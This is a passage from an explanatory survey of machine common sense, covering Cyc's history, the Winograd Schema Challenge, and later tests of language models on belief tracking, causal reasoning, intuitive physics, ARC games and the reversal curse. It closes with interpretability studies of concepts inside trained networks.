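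Lenat had given up on complete inference long before, so in one sense Cyc lost nothing. But the episode bears on whether knowledge alone is enough, because adding facts did not by itself give Cyc a quick way to use them. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its staff asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often then wrote another special reasoner. Bobrow and Stefik had warned in 1987 that someone has to work out where a new fact applies.

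### What outsiders could see

In 2001 Cycorp released part of Cyc's knowledge base as OpenCyc, and for a time it planned to add everything else after a delay. The last version, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about which classes are subclasses of others. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc. A larger edition for researchers became unavailable around 2019.

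Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour giving machines explicit knowledge, complained in 2015 that outsiders could not judge Cyc. Several organisations had evaluated it privately, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Outsiders could not even tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense and how much with medical records or terrorism.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explained why Cyc would be difficult to test. Unlike translation software, it has no obvious task. People wrote its assertions by hand, so nearly all of them are presumably true, and the important question is how much is missing. Nobody has a list of all common sense to check against. Even with enough rules, a program must avoid using the wrong ones. Cycorp's few published examples mostly combined class membership with simple restrictions on what can do what. Davis suggested that Cycorp choose its own task,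 such as rejecting impossible readings from machine translations, and show that Cyc was good at it. He added that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure".

Lenat said in his defence that he was building a system and did not need to write papers about it. Cycorp had no debt, its staff owned most of it, and customers kept paying. Davis accepted that those customers must be fairly satisfied, but Liu found no known commercial use beyond what ordinary database and expert-system firms also sell. Forbus, whose group worked with Cyc's representations for decades, made a better case for Cyc. In an email that Marcus quoted in his obituary of Lenat, Forbus said that industry now has knowledge bases with billions of facts, but that Cyc's can express more of what people can think. He was right, and this helps explain why researchers borrowed Cyc's categories more readily than they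 used Cyc itself.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Cycorp's staff looked for unstated knowledge in sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Replacing "head" with "roof" makes "its" refer to the barn, because barns have roofs but no heads.

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine intelligence. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, who had published the original version of the sentence about demonstrators and violence in 1972. The best-known pair is:

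- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

People find these easy. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so Levesque expected that counting which words occur together would not help. Lenat agreed, and often cited such sentences as the mark of real understanding, but Cycorp never published Cyc's score on them.

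At the only formal contest, in 2016, the best program got 58 per cent right on a first round where guessing would have scored about 45. Two years later Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried something very simple. They replaced "it" with each candidate and asked a language model which version made the rest of the sentence more probable:

P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)

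P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase)

If the first number is higher, the answer is the trophy. Scores on the standard set of 273 problems then rose quickly:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 language models together | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without practice on such problems | 71% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, after practice on similar problems | 90% |
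| 2020 | GPT-3, without practice on such problems | 88% |

People score between 92 and 97 per cent, depending on the study.

Critics suspected that the models were using unintended clues in the problems. In one problem, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. People remove trees and repair roofs, so word association is enough to work out what "it" means. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such problems among the 273. Some of the problems were also on the web, and OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, though the model's score was only slightly lower on the rest.

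Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues answered with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, and used a program to filter out those with easy statistical clues. The best model of 2019 got 79 per cent right, compared with 94 per cent for people. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues scored models more strictly, giving credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Scored this way, and without training on such problems, the popular models of the time did no better than chance.

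These were good objections to the early scores, but they became weaker as models improved. GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only five examples. By then, Davis, Marcus and three colleagues had published a paper titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They thought the test could no longer show that a model lacked common sense, though they did not think that passing it amounted to having common sense.

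Cycorp also produced its own test, CycIC, with questions generated from Cyc. In 2021 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reported that a neural network they had trained on several sets of common-sense questions scored 94 per cent on it. The questions followed templates, which probably made them easier to learn.

### Asking a network for facts

Other researchers used a store of written common sense to train a network, and then let the network extend it. For ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues published in 2019, paid volunteers on the web wrote what usually comes before and after some 24,000 everyday events. The entries for one event look roughly like this:

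- X pays Y a compliment —X's intention→ to be nice
- X pays Y a compliment —Y's reaction→ feels flattered
- X pays Y a compliment —Y then wants→ to return the compliment

ATOMIC had 877,000 such entries, but it was no help with events it didn't list. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues therefore took a language model already trained on books and trained it further to complete ATOMIC's entries. The resulting model, COMET, could write likely causes and effects for a new event. Human judges accepted 77.5 per cent of its first answers, and 91.7 per cent when it was trained on ConceptNet instead. It did worse without the earlier training on books, so some of its performance came from that training.

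In a 2022 paper, Peter West and colleagues used GPT-3, instead of people, to write millions of common-sense statements, and trained a second model to discard the bad ones. Judges accepted 96 per cent of the statements that passed the strictest filter, compared with 87 per cent of those that people had written for ATOMIC's successor.

Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base without further training. They gave BERT, a network that had learned to fill in missing words, sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Its first choice was right 32 per cent of the time across 41 relations from Wikidata. A system built to extract facts from text scored 34 per cent, with help in recognising names. BERT reached 75 per cent on relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as countries and capitals. It scored only 19 per cent on facts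 from ConceptNet, where several answers are often reasonable but the test accepted only one.

Researchers soon found problems with comparing BERT to a knowledge base. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that it completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Nina Poerner and colleagues found that it often guessed where people came from by how their names sounded. An inference engine that held both statements about birds could at least detect the contradiction, but BERT had learned many facts from text without any procedure for keeping them consistent.

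### What the models refute, and what they don't

Language models start from random numbers and learn without hand-written axioms, which refutes Lenat's claim that a system like Cyc needed a first layer of knowledge written by hand. He may well have been right that learning happens only "at the fringe of what one already knows", since a network in training gets common words and simple grammar right before it can follow a story.

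Lenat also underestimated what statistical methods could become. In one of his examples, a typing error has Huck resting his bare toes on "the warm rough wooden sock". Lenat said that Cyc could guess "dock", even though "sock" and "toes" often occur together. The example is a fair criticism of a program that counts pairs of words, but a language model estimates the next word from everything before it, including "rough" and "wooden", which make "dock" far more likely than "sock".

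This supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle fairly well. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion word-pieces. No small set of elegant learning rules worked without vast amounts of text, and people with common sense had written that text. Lenat was right about how much knowledge a machine would need, but wrong that people had to encode it by hand.

Lenat wrote in 1995 that nobody knew whether Cyc was necessary or whether users could get far enough with something simpler, and that "the question will be settled empirically". Cyc now seems to have been unnecessary for most of the uses he listed then, such as finding information, checking grammar and completing half-written letters.

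Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers find it satisfying to build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and that this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computing power overtake theirs. Sutton cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that people should build in only the methods for finding and learning things. Rodney Brooks, also a critic of hand-written knowledge, replied within a week that successful networks contain plenty of human design. For example, engineers gave image-recognition networks a structure that treats a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right. Brooks's point limits Sutton's conclusion but does little to support Cyc, because designing such a structure is very different from writing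 30 million assertions.

### Lenat's last paper

Lenat and Marcus published their case a month before Lenat died in August 2023. They rejected the same bet Sutton had made, calling it a hope for a "free lunch", though they did not mention him. Their main complaint was that training makes a language model's output plausible but not necessarily correct. They listed sixteen things a trustworthy system should be able to do, including explaining itself, making deductions, withdrawing a conclusion when the facts change, and keeping track of what other people believe.

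Cyc's clearest advantage over a language model is that it can show how it reached an answer. Suppose it is asked whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has the rules that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of those we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. It can print the whole chain, with the source of each rule, so a reader who doubts the answer can see which step to dispute. A language model will also write out reasons if asked, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

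Their examples of failure have aged less well. ChatGPT had answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also gave wrong answers when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they were not round. Models of 2026 answer all three correctly. Lenat and Marcus thought the question about cats should be hard because nobody ever writes the answer down, but people constantly write sentences that take it for granted, and that seems to be enough for a model to learn it.

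Another of their examples was weak from the start. They cited a finding that GPT-4 had become much worse within months at telling whether a number is prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test used only primes. The model had gone from calling nearly every number prime to calling nearly every number composite, and had probably never checked any of them. A current model can check whether a number is prime by writing and running a short program.

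The complaint that output can be plausible without being correct still holds for invented sources. ChatGPT gave a doctor a reference to a medical article that did not exist, and gave lawyers six imaginary court cases. Models that search the web can now check a reference before giving it, but courts were still finding invented cases in hundreds of filings in 2025. More common sense would not fix this, because nobody can tell from knowledge of everyday life whether a particular court case exists.

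Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could generate billions of true but unstated sentences for the models to train on, and could check their output. The models could in turn translate English into CycL. When GPT-3 was asked to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain day, its translation looked right at first glance but made the date the thing doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from the English. Cyc had never managed to read, and Lenat, who had once held that no machine could read without something like Cyc, now hoped that language models would read for it.

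## Testing language models on objects, causes and other minds, 2022 to 2026

Lenat and Marcus tested ChatGPT with single questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. One answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of what a system knows. The stuff rule in a knowledge base covers every lump of peanut butter, including lumps nobody has mentioned, whereas a language model may answer a question correctly because its training text contained a similar one. Varying the question helps to show whether the model is applying general knowledge or relying on a similar example. The answer should stay the same when only the names or wording change, and it should change when a relevant fact does.

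### Where will Sally look?

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced a test of whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the box" is reporting where the marble is rather than where Sally believes it is.

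Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models a set of false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-old children.

New stories rule out memorised answers, but a model may still have learned how such stories usually go. Tomer Ullman tested for this in 2023 by making small edits to stories that should have changed the answer. In one example, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn and would no longer hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for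 changes like this.

Later models also failed on altered stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a program picked out stories that were hard for models, and GPT-4o got only 9 per cent right. But adults fail some altered versions too, so these failures alone don't distinguish models from people.

Sahin and colleagues looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, to see how they solve the ordinary version. The researchers compared beliefs with two other records that can go out of date: a photograph of a scene that later changes, and a copy of a list in a computer program, which keeps its old contents when the original changes. Each model has well over a thousand attention heads, small components that pass information between words. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with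 its output from a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted.

In Qwen, mostly the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three cases, and a later group retrieved the answer. A signal taken from the photograph problems even shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief problems. This mechanism is more general than a memorised story about Sally, but it looks like a way of handling any outdated record and need not involve a concept of mind. Cyc's builders had similarly stored beliefs in the same kind of context as everything else. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have parts that deal only with beliefs.

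### Beliefs about beliefs

Harder tests involve what one person thinks another person thinks. If Ann and Bob watch a cake go into the cupboard, Bob leaves, and Ann moves it to the fridge, then Ann thinks the cake is in the fridge and thinks Bob believes it is in the cupboard. The two answers depend on different events because Bob missed the move. If he had stayed to watch, both answers would be the fridge, and anyone who knew where the cake was could give them without considering Ann or Bob.

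*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most questions in older tests have this weakness. Hi-ToM, for example, has 120 questions of the form "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is?" Only three of them depend on four separate events. In 85 per cent, the answer is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question. This makes it harder to interpret the perfect score on Hi-ToM that *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. Its method builds each character's view from the previous character's. An adaptation of that method by You and colleagues scored 79 per cent with GPT-6 Sol.

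They then wrote a test, HopToM, in which every level of a main question depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models had to answer directly:

| Levels of belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
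| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

People got about 9 per cent right at levels four and five, though they saw only three stories and could not reread them. Failure at that depth therefore doesn't show that a model lacks common sense. The scores at two levels are more worrying, because people need to keep track of such beliefs in ordinary conversation. Even this test may leave a shortcut, as some scores rise at level five, and You and colleagues suspect this is because the answer there tends to be an early location in the story.

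The models did much better when an ordinary program worked out the answer for them. The model reads the story once and records who saw each move and who knew that they saw it, and the program then searches these records for the answer. On written stories with five levels, GPT-6 Sol scored 44 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 90 per cent with this method. The records are in effect a small knowledge base, and the program is its inference engine. GPT-6 Sol could evidently extract most of the facts but was unreliable at combining them.

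### A full moon over the garden

CLadder, a program from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from causal models of the kind Pearl developed. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities, and concerns observations, interventions or counterfactuals. In an item reproduced in *CausalEval* (2024), a full moon directly affects the weather and the sprinkler, which both affect the ground. The ground is wet 38 per cent of the time without a full moon and 43 per cent of the time with one. The question is whether the full moon negatively affects the ground through the weather and the sprinkler.

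Every path from the moon to the ground goes through the weather or the sprinkler, and nothing in the story causes the full moon. The effect in question is therefore the whole difference of five points, which is positive, so the answer is no. But one can also get this answer without the graph, by noticing that 43 is more than 38.

For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used CLadder to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 answered 55.5 per cent correctly, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 93.5 per cent correctly when allowed to reason before answering. A simple statistical classifier scored 87 per cent after training on surface features, such as certain phrases and which of two numbers was larger. When the researchers removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most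 4.2 percentage points. Even with all the probabilities removed, the models did better than chance. On one question, GPT-5.2 was always right with the word "hard-working" but almost always wrong when "hard" was deleted from it.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned patterns specific to CLadder's questions. The "hard-working" case is good evidence for this. The missing graph is weaker evidence, because a competent reasoner without the graph would also guess from the numbers and often be right. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their own question generator and found that, without filtering, 58 per cent of its questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered by a simpler calculation.

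The two groups also disagree about a related test, CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues found that every leading model, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored at chance on it. Dai and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 68 per cent. Part of the gap may be because Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Dai and colleagues also consider CounterBench's questions ambiguous, and they judged 8 of 50 sampled CLadder questions faulty. That count may be too high, since one question they call unanswerable has an answer, for the same reason as the question about the moon.

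A better variation would keep the numbers and change the causal arrows. The test could reuse the kidney operations but replace stone size with blood pressure after the operation. A model that only compares numbers would give the same answer to both versions.

### From correlations to causes

Corr2Cause works in the opposite direction. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, describe which variables in a closed system are correlated, and ask whether a causal claim follows. The claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, discuss an item with five variables, A to E. Its description comes down to four independences:

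- A and B are independent.
- B and D are independent given A and C, meaning that once we know A and C, learning B reveals nothing more about D.
- C and E are independent given A and B.
- D and E are independent given A and C.

Do A and C have a common effect?

1. No arrow joins a pair that can be made independent. Of the ten pairs, this leaves A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. A and B are both linked to C, yet they are independent. If C caused either of them, they would be correlated, so both arrows point into C. By the same argument, both point into E.
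3. If D caused C, then B and D would both be causes of C, and knowing C would make them dependent, just as wet grass links rain to the sprinkler. But B and D are independent given A and C, so C causes D.
4. If D caused A, there would be a loop from A to C to D and back, which the test rules out. So A causes D.

D is therefore a common effect of A and C, and the answer is yes. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, lost the link between A and D, and answered no. When Sun and colleagues had it first write out the graph in a fixed format, it answered yes.

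About 15 per cent of the claims in the test set are true, so a model that always answers no gets about 85 per cent right. Researchers therefore report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model accepts most of the true claims and few false ones.

| System | Original | Claims reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 | | |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 29 | | |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on such items, 2023 | 95 | 55 | 68 |
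| o3-mini, with the method explained, 2025 | 66 | | |
| o3-mini, one stage at a time, 2025 | 84 | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B, writing out the graph, 2026 | 86 | 84 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, writing out the graph, 2026 | 89 | | |

The o3-mini scores come from *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025). Part of the rise since 2023 comes from better instructions, as GPT-4 was not given an explanation of the method. The last two columns are more informative. RoBERTa's score fell sharply when the wording changed because it had mostly learned the wording of its training items. Qwen, which Sun and colleagues had not trained on the task, lost only a few points.

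Sun and colleagues also hid the description and gave Qwen a different graph that reversed the correct answer. Qwen switched to the new answer in 90 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that Qwen uses the graph it is given, although there may be no counterpart to that graph inside the network.

### Behind the screen

A language model can write that solid objects don't pass through one another because people have written it many times. Researchers therefore use video to test whether a model's predictions follow this rule. Psychologists show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure how long they look at each. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the equivalent for a video model is to calculate from its predictions how surprising each frame is. If the model has learned that objects persist, this measure should be higher for an impossible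 video than for a possible one.

The IntPhys test uses matched pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) lists the test's three kinds of violation: an object vanishes behind a screen and reappears somewhere else, jumps from one place to another, or passes through another object. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports on V-JEPA, a model trained on ordinary videos to predict an abstract description of each hidden region instead of its pixels. V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events for several properties, including the persistence of objects and the constancy of their shapes. Even models trained on one week of video, without any axioms about objects, did better than chance.

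A model with a stable notion of an object should still apply it when the camera moves. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests this with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. Most models scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, while people were nearly perfect. These results suggest that the models tested had learned regularities that held only in simple scenes, but they don't cover the models of late 2026.

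### Games without instructions

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. Each puzzle shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid.

Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), children typically have before the age of four. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists the four kinds that Chollet chose:

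- objects, as distinct things with properties
- goals, including agents and what they are trying to do
- numbers and counting
- basic geometry and topology, such as connection, containment and rotation

Upper ontologies cover many of the same concepts. Chollet assumed that the solver already has these concepts rather than writing axioms for them, and ARC tests whether the solver can combine them in new ways.

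The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. As *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes, the player has to find out by exploring what the goal is and how the game works. When the full test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, and leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz gives the later scores in two posts of November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*:

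| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | |

Only the standard column allows a fair comparison between the two companies' models. The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how much a score can depend on the setup around a model.

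Either way, this is a large change in eight months, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain it. But finishing a game does not prove that a player has understood its goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that explored systematically and kept track of the game's states, but did no learning. On an early version of the test, it solved a median of 30 levels out of 52, far more than the language models of the time. Changing a single rule partway through a game could separate understanding from search, because a player who had worked out the old rule should need only a few moves to find the new one.

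### Who directed the film?

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when the question starts from B. They used invented celebrities, so that the models could not have read about them before. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) quotes one of their training sentences, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model that has learned this may complete the sentence from her name, but fail to name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. In a knowledge base, one axiom makes every such fact available in both directions:

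∀x ∀y (Directs(x, y) ↔ DirectedBy(y, x))

The failure concerns facts a model learned in training. Models are much more flexible with facts given in the prompt.

Not every sentence of the form "A is B" should be reversible, since "a canary is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a canary. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the correct inverse of each relation, because swapping the two names may not give a valid inverse. A model therefore has to learn which relations can be reversed and how, information that an ontology would contain explicitly.

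The problem persists in ordinary training, but researchers now have several remedies. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on many facts in both directions and on some in only one. Models that learned only to predict the next word scored close to zero when asked to reverse the one-direction facts. Models that also had to fill in hidden words did much better, scoring 45 to 86 per cent on the invented celebrities, depending on the method. If the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, the score fell to zero again. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with ordinary next-word prediction after an addition to the training data.

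A model that answers correctly in both directions may still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and in some of their models the two were about as far apart as unrelated facts. They think these models store two separate entries. Their language models were small, with at most 4 billion adjustable numbers, so larger ones may differ. A direct test would be to train a model to change its answer in one direction, for example to name a new director for a film, and then ask it which film that director made.

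## The concepts inside trained models and how they match ours, 2011 to 2026

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it stores a fact once or twice, or whether it has a concept such as *animal* at all. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers must work out what, if anything, they represent.

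### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To look for *animal*, researchers collect the activations for many words, label each word as an animal or not, and train the probe on some of them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the word as an animal if the total is high enough. If the probe classifies new words correctly, the activations contain the information. But the model may never use that information, and a more powerful probe may be computing much of the answer itself. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

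An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The researcher changes the activations, for example by pushing them in the direction that the probe associates with animals, and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. If it does, the model uses something in that direction, at least for the sentences tested, though it may also represent animals elsewhere.

With probes and interventions, someone has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for concepts without labels. It rebuilds each list of activations from a much larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). People then look at the words that activate each feature most. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) gives examples from GPT-2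 XL. One feature responds to "dog", "house", "car", "table" and "tree", and another to "believed", "wanted", "thought", "decided" and "agreed".

These look like the categories of physical object and mental state from an upper ontology. But a person or a language model chooses the names after seeing a few examples, and many descriptions would fit the same five words. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features in one large test. A list of features is therefore one possible description of a network, and probably not an inventory of the concepts the network itself uses.

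### A board learned from moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the model each game as a list of squares, such as "C5", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

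The trained model's first-choice move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to work out whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained model, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained one. They then changed the model's activations until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method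 worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model's activations represent a disc as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white, because the two black cases (1, 1 and −1, −1) average to the same point as the two white ones. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Adding a direction from this probe to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average.

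The model had learned the board, but in different terms from those the first researchers looked for. People can translate between the two once they know whose turn it is. The board also does not fully explain the model's play, since late in the game the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the reliance on probes but reports more direct evidence for a learned board, from seven types of model including Llama 2 and Mistral.

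### Animal, mammal, dog

Researchers can compare a model's activations with the actual state of an Othello board, but for ordinary concepts they need another standard, and many use WordNet's hierarchy. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) asked how a model might represent the fact that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. They argued that a direction for *mammal* should distinguish mammals from other animals without changing whether something is an animal. This implies that the vector from *animal* to *mammal* is at right angles to the vector for *animal*.

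In three dimensions, the vectors might be:

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, −1, 0), dog = (1, 1, 1)

We can test whether a dog is an animal by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives 1, the same as for *animal* with itself. *Dog* with *mammal* gives 2, the same as *mammal* with itself, while *dog* with *bird* gives 0. Each more specific concept's vector is the general concept's vector plus a step of its own, so birds and mammals stay at separate points, whereas TransE would put them at the same point.

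Park and colleagues applied a change of coordinates that their theory requires, estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma model, and found the predicted right angles. They later extended the work to LLaMA-3. However, the post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles almost everywhere, even where no hierarchy should exist. The angles alone are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a taxonomy.

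Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the geometry. Words that are closer in WordNet also tend to occur near each other more often in text. Suppose that, on some scale, a word's association with itself is 1, with its sibling (flower with tree, bird with fish) 0.5, and with the other two words 0.2. Any vectors that reproduce these numbers vary along four patterns:

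| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 1.9 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

The strength is the sum of a word's associations, each taken with its sign in the row. For flower in the second row, this is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. The broad division is stronger than the narrow ones whenever siblings occur together more often than cousins. Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this and found the pattern in both Gemma and word2vec, a much simpler method that gives each word a vector based on its neighbours in text. So the hierarchy is real, but it may be a by-product of word statistics, with no part of the model devoted to subclasses.

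### Agents, kinds and essential properties

Studies of more general categories have mostly used interventions. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched four small models for the connections that carry the distinction between agents and inanimate causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" is normally followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" is normally followed by something like a storm. They ran the "flooded" sentence but copied in the activity of selected connections from the "inspected" one, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted towards people.

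In Qwen 3 4B, 1.7 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the difference. The other three models needed 7 to 13 per cent. Disabling the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the effect. But when Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the possible answers, using names instead of common nouns, these circuits got 5 to 52 per cent right. The full models got 84 to 94 per cent, so they can evidently make the distinction in other ways too.

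*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent who did what in a sentence, which is different from representing what could be an agent. It compared "the tiger punched the panther" with a passive sentence of the same meaning and with "the panther punched the tiger". In four older models, the overall activations for a sentence reflected its grammar more than who punched whom. Some attention heads tracked the roles reliably, so the information was available, but it influenced the overall activations less than it influences people's judgments of similarity.

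*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) tests the instance and subclass relations. One example replaces part of the model's activations for Amsterdam with the corresponding part for Australia. The model should then complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country" instead of "city", but still place Amsterdam in the Netherlands. With one of the best methods, Qwen3-8B gave the new class about 59 per cent of the time and kept the other facts 74 per cent of the time. The best corresponding figures for subclasses were 54 and 59 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did worse, keeping other facts only 35 per cent of the time for instances and 21 per cent for subclasses.

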